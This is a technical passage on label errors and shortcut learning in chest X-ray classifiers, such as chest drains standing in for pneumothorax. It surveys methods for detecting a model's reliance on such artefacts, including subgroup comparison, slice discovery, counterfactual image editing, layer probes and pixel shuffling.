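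Developers also have to decide what to do with uncertain labels, which can outnumber positive ones. In CheXpert's training set, 8.3% of studies are uncertain for pneumonia and only 2.4% are positive. Irvin and colleagues tried ignoring uncertain labels, counting them as positive, counting them as negative, replacing them with the predictions of a previously trained network, and treating uncertainty as a third class. No method was best for every finding. For atelectasis (partial collapse of lung tissue), counting them as positive gave an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.81 for counting them as negative. For consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), counting them as negative did better, at 0.93 against 0.90. These differences come from only 200 studies, and the confidence intervals overlap. *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence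 Model Development* (2025) compared counting uncertain labels as positive with counting them as negative on X-rays of the collarbone, elbow and thumb, and found no difference in the resulting classifiers.

### Measured errors

Those F1 scores measure how well the labels match the reports. To find out how well the labels match the images, Oakden-Rayner looked at 50 ChestX-ray14 images for each label. He first accepted any label that the image could plausibly support, then applied a standard closer to clinical practice. The last column gives Wang and colleagues' estimates, from checking labels against reports in another collection.

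| Label | Correct, lenient standard | Correct, clinical standard | Correct according to reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Pleural effusion | 74% | 70% | 93% |
| Cardiomegaly | 70% | 52% | 100% |
| Mass | 64% | 46% | 75% |
| Pneumonia | 60% | 50% | 66% |
| Emphysema | 14% | 10% | – |
| Normal | 76% | 62% | 87% |

In 86% of cases, images labelled "emphysema" showed subcutaneous emphysema, which is air under the skin, rather than the lung disease. Subcutaneous emphysema can accompany a pneumothorax or a chest drain, so a network trained on this label may partly learn to recognise patients with those.

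Oakden-Rayner blames the reports for much of the remaining error. Radiologists write for the doctor who ordered the scan, and they leave out what that doctor already knows or does not need. They may write only that the image has not changed since the last one. Such omissions explain why images labelled normal can show disease, but they do not explain the error his table mostly measures, where images labelled with a disease show no sign of it. In those cases, the software may have misread the report, or the radiologist may have known the diagnosis from another test.

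The effect of omission is clearer in MURA, the collection of limb X-rays, because radiologists marked each study as normal or abnormal during their routine work, with no software involved. When Oakden-Rayner reviewed 714 studies, the "abnormal" label covered 92% of fractures and 85% of metal implants, but only 60% of degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that radiologists often pass over worn joints as unimportant. Labelling more images in the same way would not correct this, because the new labels would leave out the same findings.

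Rafferty and colleagues found even lower agreement in two other collections. Two radiologists each reviewed 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, 20 for each of six labels, and agreed with only 49% to 59% of the labels. For pneumothorax, agreement was 20% to 40%. At least one radiologist disagreed with the label on 70 of the CheXpert images, and in 64 of those the original report supported the radiologist. Rafferty and colleagues conclude that the software often misread the text. In one example, it labelled a patient as having pneumonia although the report's conclusion was "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia".

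This is hard to reconcile with the labeller's F1 scores for pneumothorax. If 90 of 1,000 reports described a pneumothorax, the other 910 denied one, and the software misread 2% of the denials, it would produce 18 false labels, and 83% of the positive labels would still be correct. Some of the disagreement probably comes from faint signs. The two radiologists disagreed on about a fifth of the images, usually because one accepted the label and the other could see nothing. With only 20 images per label, each image also changes the result by five percentage points. The audit shows that doubtful labels are common, but it gives only a rough estimate of how common.

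### Language models as labellers

Large language models make fewer of these reading errors. *Who labels best?* tested 22 of them on CT reports about pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The two best reached an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0.92 for radiologists and 0.81 for a rule-based program. *Clinical entity augmented retrieval for clinical information extraction* gives F1 scores of 0.90 to 0.99 for six models identifying pneumothorax in CheXpert reports.

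A labelling method can have high accuracy and still miss many findings, because most findings are absent from most reports. In the study of arm and hand X-rays, GPT-4o's labels were correct in 60,618 of 61,488 cases, or 98.6%. The rule-based program in the embolism study was almost as accurate, at 98.5%, even though it missed 22% of the findings that were present.

A language model can also check existing labels. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (Yamagishi, 2026) compared GPT-5.4's labels with those of CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans. The two sets agreed on 96.4% of 439,812 labels, leaving about 16,000 disagreements. Radiologists reviewed 97 of these and sided with GPT-5.4 in 72. At that rate, accepting every GPT-5.4 label would correct about three errors for each one it introduced. The radiologists sided with GPT-5.4 more often on swollen lymph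 nodes, in 91 of 99 cases.

Even an accurate model cannot recover a finding that the radiologist left out of the report, but comparing the report with the image could reveal the omission. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) describes a small language model that compares a report with an image classifier's scores. In a controlled test, it correctly identified whether the two agreed for 98.5% of pairs, compared with 80.5% for keyword rules. It still needs to be tested on images paired with their own reports. Using such a tool to clean labels is risky if the classifier relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax. The classifier will then give low scores to untreated pneumothoraces, and the tool may flag correct reports as mistakes.

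### How poor labels strengthen a shortcut

Without a label for drains, nobody can compare a classifier's results on images with and without them. A broad device label is only a partial substitute. In the invented hospital with 10,000 X-rays, 68% of images with a drain showed pneumothorax, compared with 1% of the others. Suppose 5,600 of the images contain some device, a share similar to CheXpert's, including all 590 with a drain. If pneumothorax is equally common in all images without a drain, about 8% of images with a device will show it, compared with 1% of those without. The link between devices and pneumothorax therefore looks much weaker than the link between drains and pneumothorax, which the network can use.

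Wrong disease labels can also make the drain a better predictor of the label than the appearance of the lung. After treatment, the lung may have re-expanded while the drain is still in place and the report still mentions the pneumothorax. The positive label then trains the classifier to associate the drain with pneumothorax, even though the lung no longer shows one. Oakden-Rayner observed that many pneumothorax images with drains showed no other sign of the disease.

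Suppose this is true of 200 of the 400 invented pneumothorax images with drains, and that 40 of the 100 labels on images without drains are also wrong. Only 260 of the 500 images labelled positive would then show a collapsed lung. A program that detected all 260 with no false alarms would have a sensitivity of 52% against these labels and an AUROC of 0.76. The rule that flags every drain would still have an AUROC of 0.89. Training and testing on these labels would therefore both favour the drain rule over a perfect reading of the lungs. If label errors were equally common in images with and without drains, both the drain and the collapsed lung would predict the label less well.

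The nearest real measurement comes from Oakden-Rayner, who found that 60% of pneumothorax labels were correct on images without drains, compared with 90% overall. If 80% of his 50 images had drains, as he reports for the class, the 60% is based on about ten images. That would also mean he counted nearly all the labels on images with drains as correct, even though the lung often did not look collapsed. He therefore probably accepted the drain as evidence, and would have found more errors in that group with a stricter standard. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues later gave positive predictive values of 0.90 for images with drains and 0.60 for images without. These values are so similar to the earlier percentages that they may describe the labels and not the network's predictions.

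### Drain labels from non-experts and from another network

Cheplygina and colleagues created NEATX to supply some of the missing device labels. It includes the drain labels that two non-experts made for pneumothorax images in ChestX-ray14. The two worked independently and could record doubt on a scale from 0 to 1, and NEATX includes only the images that both were certain about. They also labelled 1,011 PadChest images for four kinds of tube.

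Cheplygina and colleagues compared labels from two people without medical training with PadChest's own labels. They measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.91 for tracheostomy tubes (breathing tubes through the neck) and 0.72 for chest drains, but agreement was only moderate for feeding tubes and for breathing tubes through the mouth. People without medical training can evidently label some devices well, although these two had studied the task more carefully than paid crowdsourcing workers probably would. Cheplygina and colleagues recommend using such labels to train models but not to compare them.

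NEATX covers only images with pneumothorax. Researchers can use it to separate diseased cases with a drain from those without one, but not to find disease-free images with drains, where a classifier that relies on drains as a shortcut would produce false positives. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) filled this gap by training a DenseNet on the NEATX labels and using it to predict drains in the disease-free images.

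That moves the detector from a group in which most patients have a drain to one in which few do. In Pedersen and colleagues' study, this detector labelled 46% of the disease-free test images as containing a drain. If only 2% of those images truly contained one, as in the invented hospital, and the detector found 90% of those drains, it would also have to flag 45% of the images without a drain to reach that total. Only about 4% of the images labelled "drain" would then contain one. The detector may be responding to other tubes and wires, which are common in hospital patients. Anyone who uses predicted device labels should first check a random sample by eye, including images that the detector marked as having no device.

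### Training on images with text

A model trained on image-text pairs doesn't need a fixed list of labels. In the usual design, called CLIP, one network converts each image into a list of numbers and a second network does the same for each text. Let sᵢⱼ be the similarity between image i and text j, from −1 to 1. For a batch of n pairs, the penalty is

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log[ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

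plus the same expression with images and texts exchanged. The constant τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. Training makes each image more similar to its own text and less similar to the other texts in the batch.

To use such a model as a classifier, Sourget and colleagues compared each X-ray with two phrases, "Chest pneumothorax" and "Chest No Findings". If the similarities are s₁ and s₀, the probability of disease is

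p = exp(s₁) / [ exp(s₁) + exp(s₀) ]

The training penalty falls when the model uses any feature that helps match an image with its report. If many reports mention both a chest tube and a pneumothorax, the model can learn to associate the tube with the word "pneumothorax". Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024) explain in *RAVL* why this is a particular risk in specialist fields. General models learn from millions of varied image-text pairs collected from the web, which makes them more robust. Developers then adapt them on a much smaller specialist collection, in which two things may nearly always appear together. The text usually has no separate labels for classes or subgroups, so developers can't easily count how often that happens.

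MedCLIP was designed to overcome the shortage of paired images and reports. As Pedersen and colleagues describe it, the model compares the medical concepts in images and texts, using a standard medical vocabulary called the UMLS, instead of matching each image to its own report. It learns to make an image and a text as similar as their concepts are, even when they come from different patients, so 1,000 images and 1,000 texts give a million possible training pairs. This also fixes a fault in the ordinary penalty, which pushes an image of fluid around the lungs away from another patient's report of the same condition.

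The extra combinations do not add new patients or observations. If a collection has labels but no reports, the concepts for an image can come only from its labels. A pneumothorax treated with a drain and an untreated one with the same disease label would then match the same texts, so the training target would not help the model separate the drain from the disease.

### Captions built from labels

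Kumar and colleagues took a simpler approach, using a caption template to train their image editor, PRISM. The template gives all patients without findings the same sentence, "Normal chest X-ray with no significant findings".

Fourteen yes-or-no labels allow at most 16,384 different captions for more than 200,000 images, and far fewer occur in practice. The captions leave out the side and size of a finding, the kind of device, whether the disease is new or improving, whether the radiologist was sure, and whether a drain is there to treat the pneumothorax or for some other reason. A wrong label also produces a wrong sentence that looks as authoritative as a correct one.

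Kumar and colleagues edited images with instructions such as "severe pleural effusion" and "lots of medical devices", but the labels don't include severity or number. The model must have learned the meaning of "severe" and "lots of" from its earlier training on general images and text, and that meaning may not match a radiologist's. Developers who use CheXpert may no longer need templates, because CheXpert Plus, a 2024 release which Rafferty and colleagues cite, adds the radiologists' reports.

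### Whether image-text models avoid the shortcut

Sourget and colleagues tested six image-text models on ChestX-ray14, comparing pneumothorax cases with and without drains. They used an adjusted AUPRC, which allows for the different prevalence in the two groups:

adjusted AUPRC = 1 − log(AUPRC) / log(prevalence)

Random scoring gives about 0 and perfect ranking gives 1. Five of the models scored between 0.09 and 0.30 higher on the cases with drains. The paper's abstract reports this gap for all six models, but its results exclude CXR-CLIP, which could hardly detect pneumothorax on MIMIC-CXR (AUROC 0.45).

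As with older networks, the gap is hard to interpret, because cases without drains may simply be harder to see. Learning from reports has not removed it, however. Calibration was also poor in all six models, and three of them gave every image a probability near 0.5. The formula for p may explain this, since an s₁ of 0.35 and an s₀ of 0.25, which would be a clear preference for disease, give a p of only 0.52. Such a model can still rank patients well, but its output can't be used as a probability.

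To examine MedCLIP more closely, Pedersen and colleagues trained their 17 small classifiers, called linear probes, on pneumothorax in ChestX-ray14 and, separately, on pneumothorax and cardiomegaly in PadChest. For ChestX-ray14, the final probe was slightly better calibrated for images with drains than for those without, and its AUROC was only slightly higher (0.840 against 0.812).

The overall AUROC supports the suspicion that each group had its own disease-free images, which would largely hide any effect of the drain. If both groups had shared the same disease-free images, the overall AUROC would be the weighted average of the two groups' AUROCs, 0.830, but Pedersen and colleagues report 0.839. The three wrong drain labels among the five images they inspected are weaker evidence. They show that errors occur but not how often, because the five images appear to be striking examples chosen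 for a figure. The other two are a blank grey image and an X-ray of a skull.

The probes' confidence, meaning how far their predictions were from 0.5, was higher for disease-free images with a drain label than for those without one. This could mean that the drain led the model towards a false diagnosis, or that the model classified those patients as healthy with more confidence.

Their PadChest results contain better evidence of a shortcut, although they do not point it out. The images came from two makes of scanner, and the table gives the AUROC for each, with the number of diseased test images in brackets.

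| Finding | Imaging Dynamics | Philips | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.917 (909) | 0.893 (957) | 0.905 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.852 (4) | 0.801 (78) | 0.875 |

Cardiomegaly was about equally common on both scanners, and the combined result lies between the two separate ones. Pneumothorax was about eight times as common on the Philips scanner in the training images, and the combined result is higher than either separate one. Zech and colleagues found the same pattern when they pooled two hospitals with different rates of pneumonia. The figures imply that the model scored a Philips image with pneumothorax above a disease-free image from the other scanner at least 94% of the time, but above a disease-free Philips image only 80% of the time. The model therefore probably used some difference between the scanners.

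Pedersen and colleagues could not identify what that was. The scanners may produce different noise, but the Imaging Dynamics images also have an "R" marker in the corner, and the two machines may have served different patients. The study covers one model with one type of image network. PadChest also has faults, including duplicate images and conflicting records of patients' sex.

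## Testing a trained model for reliance on artefacts

Checking a dataset can reveal that a shortcut is available, but not whether a model has learned it. Won and colleagues' network, for instance, hardly used the type of surgery even though it matched the label perfectly. To find out what a trained model uses, a developer can compare its results with and without a known artefact, search its errors for unknown subgroups, edit the artefact out of the images, or examine the network's internal values. Comparing results with and without the artefact takes the least work and usually gives the clearest answer, so it should come first.

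### Comparing the four combinations of disease and artefact

The comparison requires test images labelled for both the disease and the artefact, which divides them into four groups. The developer calculates the share of images in each group that the model flags at the threshold the hospital intends to use. The table shows the results for two models at the invented hospital. One uses only the lungs and detects 70% of pneumothoraces at 95% specificity, and the other flags every image with a drain.

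| Test images | Lung program flags | Drain rule flags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumothorax, drain | 70% | 100% |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 70% | 0% |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 5% | 100% |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 5% | 0% |

A real model's results usually fall somewhere between these columns. If the model relies on the artefact, it will miss more disease when the artefact is absent and raise more false alarms when it is present. The missed cases alone are weak evidence of reliance, since an untreated pneumothorax is often smaller and harder to see. False alarms in patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax are stronger evidence, because faint disease cannot explain them.

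Wrong labels could explain those false alarms. If a little air remains around the lung but the report does not mention it, the image will be labelled negative even though the model was right to flag it. A radiologist should therefore check the flagged images before anyone concludes that the model relies on the drain.

The developer can also calculate an AUROC from the misaligned cases alone, as Kina and Petersen did. A value well below 0.5 is strong evidence of a shortcut.

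The misaligned cells are usually the smallest. If a model detects 8 of 10 untreated pneumothoraces, its sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 94%. If it detects 80 of 100, the interval runs from 71% to 87%. These figures come from the Wilson formula, in which p is the observed share, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96:

interval = [ p + z²/(2n) ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

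Ten cases therefore cannot distinguish a model that misses half of the untreated patients from one that misses one in 17.

A random test set rarely contains enough images that show the disease without the artefact to measure the detection rate precisely. A test set made up of a fifth of the invented hospital's images would include about 20 untreated pneumothoraces. If the model detected 16 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would be 58% to 92%. In *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023) used 6,666 CheXpert images, of which only 260 showed fluid around the lungs and no medical device. Their 20% test set would contain about 52 of those, and detecting 42 would give an interval of 68% to 89%.

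To get more cases, a developer can search the archive for the rare combinations instead of drawing images at random, still taking only one image per patient so that the cases are independent. Searching this way need not bias the sensitivity or specificity within a cell, but it does change the overall accuracy and the positive predictive value, which the developer must recalculate using the hospital's natural proportions. Testing many artefacts also produces chance findings. If a developer tests 20 artefacts that the model ignores, on average one will show a difference at the usual 5% significance level.

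### Searching the errors for unknown subgroups

The four-cell comparison works only for an artefact that someone has thought of and labelled. The radiologist auditing the errors of Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' model noticed the drains by eye. Slice discovery automates part of that search by grouping similar images and finding the groups on which the model does badly. A slice here means a subset of cases, not a cross-section from a scanner.

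Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, used four steps:

- They recorded the values in the classifier's last layer before the output for each image, and trained an extra layer to reduce these to 128 numbers.
- They clustered the images by these numbers, keeping diseased and disease-free images apart so that each cluster contained only one kind of error.
- They ranked the clusters by the Brier score, (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)², which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. AUROC would not work here because every image in a cluster has the same label.
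- They looked for differences between the best and worst clusters, using the recorded diseases, the available drain labels and the images themselves.

They applied this to pneumothorax classifiers trained on ChestX-ray14 and on CheXpert, with ten random splits of the data. In both collections, the classifiers gave higher scores to images with drains. In CheXpert, which had drain labels for both classes, this was true whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. This would produce fewer drains among the worst-scored pneumothorax images and more among the worst-scored disease-free ones, but their description of the clusters has the two reversed, probably by mistake.

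The drains also helped to explain why chest X-ray classifiers often perform differently for men and women, even after training on equal numbers of each. Weng and colleagues had already dismissed breast shadows as the reason. In the labelled CheXpert images, about 50% of both men and women with a pneumothorax had a drain, but among disease-free patients, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had one. A rule that flagged every image with a drain would therefore have an AUROC of 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women, even though it would treat both sexes the same.

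Olesen and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing the sexes on CheXpert images with the natural mix of drains, and again after equalising the share of drains. The gap was significant in the natural mix (p < 0.001) but not in the equalised one (p > 0.1). The ten splits shared many images, so the first result is probably less certain than its p-value suggests, and a small real gap could remain after equalising. The result still supports the idea that drains cause much of the gap. In ChestX-ray14, drains were more common among men with a pneumothorax than among women with one (49.5% against 42.8%), so the same shortcut could favour men there and women in CheXpert.

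The method also suggested a new shortcut. For atelectasis, or partial collapse of lung tissue, Olesen and colleagues noticed that the best and worst clusters seemed to differ in how many images showed the cables of a heart monitor. They labelled 100 images from each cluster to check:

| Images | Cables in the worst cluster | Cables in the best cluster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |
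| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |

Reliance on the cables would produce this pattern, and finding it took only 400 labels. But the test was not repeated with equalised groups, so something else about monitored patients could be responsible.

Slice discovery always produces a worst cluster, even when the differences between clusters are due to chance, so a developer should confirm the result on images not used in the clustering. Somebody also has to recognise what the images in a cluster have in common, and a difference in scanner noise may not be visible the way drains and cables are.

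*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPRA, a method for images without records of age, sex or equipment. Separate models predict these properties from each image. CAPRA uses a small labelled set to measure how often the predictions are wrong, then adjusts the predicted probabilities to correct for the errors. The developer can then break down the classifier's results by predicted property instead of by unnamed cluster. On photographs of the back of the eye, labelling 2% to 5% of the images gave most of the benefit.

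CAPRA found large gaps between age groups in the eye photographs and between parts of the body in pictures of skin lesions, but its estimates of such gaps can be far off. On CheXpert, the gap was 22.5 percentage points between predicted groups and 6.3 between the true groups. On the skin images, the corresponding gaps were 10.8 and 33.4. Li and colleagues treat a smaller gap as better, but an audit needs an accurate estimate.

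For chest X-rays, they tested only sex, age and the direction of the view, not devices. A developer could add drains to these attributes, but would then depend on a drain detector. The one Pedersen and colleagues used appears to have flagged far too many images.

Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) argue in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* that clustering a network's internal values can miss faults in how a machine took or processed an image. They reason that training teaches a network to ignore signs of such faults, so its later layers may no longer contain those signs even when the faults cause errors.

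They cluster the images themselves by their frequency content. A Fourier transform separates the coarse patterns in an image, such as the outline of the chest, from fine ones, such as noise and sharp edges. If F(u, v) is the transform, the profile of an image is

P(r) = average of |F(u, v)| over all points with √(u² + v²) = r

This gives a profile of how strong the patterns are at each level of detail, regardless of their direction. Two images count as similar if their profiles have the same shape, even if one image is brighter overall.

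The team, at the company AZmed, trained a DenseNet-121 on CheXpert and tested it on the other three chest collections. For pleural effusion in ChestX-ray14, the AUROC was 0.835 overall and 0.645 in the worst group. When the team divided the same images by age, sex or view, no group had an AUROC below 0.824.

They merged every cluster with fewer than ten images into one group, which appears to be that worst group because the two have the same AUROC. If so, the result shows that the model is unreliable on unusual images but does not identify a shared fault. In two of the nine combinations of hospital and disease, the model did better than average on the merged group.

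Halimi and colleagues compared their method with two detectors of unusual images but not with slice discovery, so their main objection to slice discovery remains untested. Badgeley and colleagues' hip X-rays are some evidence against that objection, since the scanner was the largest source of variation in the network's internal values. But that network was trained on everyday photographs, not diagnoses, so its training did not push it to discard differences between scanners. A developer who suspects an acquisition fault could reasonably run both kinds of clustering.

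### Editing the artefact out of the image

Patients with drains differ from other patients in many ways, and comparing groups cannot remove all of those differences. Editing lets a developer compare two versions of the same image. Suppose the developer removes the drain and the score falls from 0.95 to 0.10 while the lungs look the same. If nothing else changed, the drain must have raised the score. DeGrave and colleagues' marker swap was a simple edit of this kind. A drain is harder to remove than a marker because it lies across the chest, so the editor has to fill in the anatomy behind it.

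Kumar and colleagues built PRISM for this purpose by adapting Stable Diffusion, a public program that generates pictures from text. An encoder compresses each X-ray into a smaller grid of numbers, and the training program adds random noise to the grid. A network called a U-Net then learns to predict the noise from the noisy grid and the caption. If ε is the noise, z_t the grid at noise level t, and c the caption, the penalty is

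L = average of ‖ ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c) ‖²

This training changes only the U-Net's weights, not the parts that compress the images and interpret the captions. To edit an X-ray, PRISM adds noise to the image's grid and then removes the noise step by step, guided by a new caption such as "chest xray of the patient without medical devices".

A filter discards edits that do not follow the instruction. It converts both images and both captions to lists of numbers, and calculates how far the change in the image, ΔX, points in the same direction as the change in the caption, ΔT:

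S = (ΔX · ΔT) / ( ‖ΔX‖ ‖ΔT‖ )

Kumar and colleagues removed edits that scored below 0.1.

When removing devices, PRISM changed each pixel by an average of 0.031, compared with 0.091 for an older editor called GANterfactual. A device classifier's output changed by 0.845 after PRISM's edits and 0.781 after GANterfactual's, and a larger change suggests more complete removal. However, each editor was tested with a different classifier and image size, so the scores are not directly comparable.

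Kumar and colleagues then added edited images to a classifier's training data. On the same held-out CheXpert images, its accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.88 for pleural effusion, from 0.87 to 0.90 for an enlarged heart, and by 0.01 to 0.02 for normal images and devices. These gains are useful, but they do not show that the classifier relies less on devices. The test images came from the same hospital, where devices still help to predict effusion, and Kumar and colleagues did not report accuracy separately for the four combinations of effusion and device.

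The classifier under test can also guide the image editor. In their 2023 experiments, Kumar and colleagues trained one network to turn diseased images into healthy ones and another to do the reverse. Each network had to change the classifier's answer while changing the image as little as possible, so the edits showed what the classifier relied on. In their CheXpert images, 91% of patients with effusion had a device, compared with 9% of healthy patients. With an ordinary classifier, the network that turned diseased images into healthy ones removed the device and left the fluid in place.

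The usual measures of edit quality did not reveal this, because the image had changed little and the classifier had changed its answer. The team therefore trained a separate artefact detector, d, and measured how much its output changed between the original image x and the edited image x′:

SCLS = | d(x) − d(x′) |

This "spurious correlation latching score" was 0.76 for the ordinary classifier and 0.22 for one trained with Group-DRO, a method that concentrates on the worst-performing group. In a second experiment, the team drew a black dot on most of the pneumonia X-rays and on few of the others, and the scores were 0.80 and 0.12 respectively. The device result is less certain, because the detector's AUROC was 1.0 for dots but only 0.82 for devices. A low score rules out only the artefact that the detector recognises, so the classifier could still be using another one.

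### Whether the editor changes the disease too

An editor meant to expose a classifier's bias can usefully share that bias. PRISM is supposed to work independently of the classifier, but it learned from CheXpert, where devices and diseases occur together. If an editor has learned that drains accompany collapsed lungs, it may draw a healthier lung when it removes a drain. The classifier's score would then fall because the lung looks healthier, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on the drain.

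Kumar and colleagues found this kind of link in PRISM. When they instructed it to remove an enlarged heart, it also removed the pacemaker but kept the tubes and heart-monitor stickers. When they instructed it to remove an effusion from the same patient's image, it left the pacemaker in place. PRISM had therefore learned to associate pacemakers with enlarged hearts in particular. Their examples don't show whether PRISM also changes the heart when it removes a pacemaker, but the association suggests that it might.

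The researchers checked PRISM's edits in three ways. First, they passed images through PRISM without requesting a change, and a classifier's outputs stayed almost the same. This suggests that the processing itself does little damage, although small lettering became unreadable. Second, they showed examples in which a classifier's output changed only for the edited finding. But that classifier was also trained on CheXpert, so it could make the same mistakes as PRISM. Third, the outputs of two image-and-text models, the general-purpose Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the biomedical LLaVA-Med, indicated that PRISM had removed an effusion from one image.

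The PRISM paper reports no review by radiologists, which would have been a better check. Its examples of faulty edits include badly redrawn anatomy behind several tubes and a patient who looked more female after the devices were removed. The paper demonstrates disease edits only for effusion and enlarged hearts, so PRISM's effect on a collapsed lung behind a drain is still unknown.

The 2023 study also relied on classifiers to judge its edits. The black dot partly avoids this problem, because the researchers added it themselves and knew that it had nothing to do with the disease. They could not be certain of this for real devices, and they proposed using outlines of the diseased area in future work.

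*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) adds diseases to normal X-rays instead of removing devices, to test whether a classifier uses one disease as a shortcut for detecting another. It combines an existing X-ray generator with an existing image editor and needs no further training. Two radiologists each reviewed 400 edited images without knowing the editing instructions, and judged 93% of the 800 realistic. The requested disease was present in 89% to 99% of the images for six findings, but in only 76% for emphysema and 70% for lung nodules, so Cooke and colleagues left those two out of later tests.

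The readers also found unrequested changes. They reported an enlarged heart in 92% of the images to which RoentMod had added fluid in the lungs, a medically plausible combination, but also in 35% to 50% of the images edited to add each of the other findings. The readers saw no unedited images, so nobody knows how often they would have called a real X-ray unrealistic or a normal heart enlarged.

This affects how to interpret the main experiment, in which Cooke and colleagues added one disease at a time and measured four existing models' scores for the other diseases. They converted the scores to percentiles to make the models comparable. In Ark+, a large general-purpose X-ray model, adding a lung mass raised the scores for all the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. Some of this increase may be a shortcut, but if the editor also enlarged the heart, the model is right to detect an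 enlarged heart. To account for this, Cooke and colleagues compared the scores with how often the readers had found each combination of findings.

They also trained a model on both real and edited images. Its AUROC rose by 3% to 19% on ChestX-ray14 and MIMIC-CXR, and by 1% to 11% for five of six findings in external tests. Because they requested only one disease in each edit, the new model tended to score any second disease too low.

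The best of these checks are also worth using when an editor is used to test for reliance on drains. One is to pass some images through the editor without requesting a change, and subtract any effect on the score. Another is to ask a radiologist, without revealing which images are edited, whether each lung looks the same in both versions. The developer can then calculate the drain's effect from the pairs in which only the drain has changed.

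### Examining the network's internal values

A saliency map, the most familiar way to examine a network, usually colours each pixel by how much a small change in it would alter the output, |∂p/∂xᵢ|. A bright patch over a laterality marker or a pacemaker is a reason to edit that object in the image and check whether the output changes. Maps have exposed visible shortcuts, but Cooke and colleagues note that experts must review large numbers of them by hand.

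They also cite studies in which some maps hardly changed after researchers replaced the network's weights with random values. Such maps probably show edges in the image rather than what the network has learned. A developer can repeat this check before trusting a map. Even a sound map shows only where the evidence lies, so when a drain ends beside the edge of a collapsed lung, it is little help in telling which of the two the network used. Maps are also poorly suited to detecting reliance on scanner noise, because the noise covers the whole image.

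Probes of individual layers, like those that Pedersen and colleagues attached to MedCLIP, can detect noise of this kind. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compares two ResNet-18 networks trained on nearly identical sets of CheXpert images. A network that uses an easy shortcut should be more confident than one that has to find the disease. When the shortcut was noise, the probes showed extreme overconfidence in the earliest layers. When the shortcut was confined to one part of the image, overconfidence became large only in later layers, probably because the network needs more processing to recognise an object than a texture.

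Earlier work by Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024), in *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, located shortcuts with two measures. Prediction depth is the layer after which the network's answer for an image stops changing. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much one set of probabilities, P, differs from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) log( P(k)/Q(k) )

Boland and colleagues used these to isolate the layers in which several kinds of shortcut appeared. They also found that a shortcut's visual complexity correlated with the depth at which it appeared and with how much the model relied on it.

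Confidence at each layer is easiest to interpret when compared with that of a similar network that has not learned the shortcut, but a developer with a finished product rarely has one. Without that comparison, high confidence in an early layer may only mean that many cases are easy. The confidence of Pedersen and colleagues' probes was similarly hard to interpret.

Probes can show that a network has encoded a property, such as the patient's age, without showing that this affects its diagnoses. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues addressed this in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) by training models to predict both the disease and the property. Researchers can vary how strongly this training makes the shared layers encode the property, and check whether stronger encoding goes with larger differences in performance between groups. If it does, the property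 is probably acting as a shortcut.

Brown and colleagues applied the test to radiology and dermatology tasks and found cases in which shortcuts did not cause the unequal performance. A developer who tried to remove the supposed shortcut in those cases would be addressing the wrong cause. Because the test involves training several versions of a model, it suits the team that built the model better than a hospital that bought it.

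### Estimating external performance by shuffling pixels

Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, tried to predict how a model would perform at another hospital without using that hospital's data. They trained one network normally and a second on images whose pixels they had shuffled at random. Shuffling destroys every shape, including the lungs, but keeps the number of pixels at each brightness. If the second network still predicts the disease, they treat its success as a shortcut and subtract it:

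estimated external AUROC = AUROC on normal images − AUROC on shuffled images + 0.5

A shuffled score at chance level therefore leaves the original estimate unchanged. The table shows six of their comparisons on chest X-rays. Some estimates differ from the formula's results by 0.01 because of rounding.

| Trained on | Own test images | Shuffled images | Estimate | External test | Actual result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
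| MIMIC-CXR | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | CheXpert | 0.73 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | ChestX-ray14 | 0.76 |
| CheXpert | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | MIMIC-CXR | 0.77 |
| CheXpert | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | ChestX-ray14 | 0.76 |
| MIMIC-CXR and ChestX-ray14 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.67 | CheXpert | 0.69 |
| Public COVID-19 images | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | Toronto hospitals | 0.64 |

The estimate for the network trained on MIMIC-CXR exactly matched its score on CheXpert. For the network trained on CheXpert, however, the ordinary test score was closer to both external results than the estimate was. Across all the data, which also included CT scans, heart tracings, breathing sounds and hospital notes, the ordinary score was too high by 0.20 on average and the estimate was too low by 0.04. The estimate was furthest off on heart tracings, where it was 0.52 and the actual result was 0.70.

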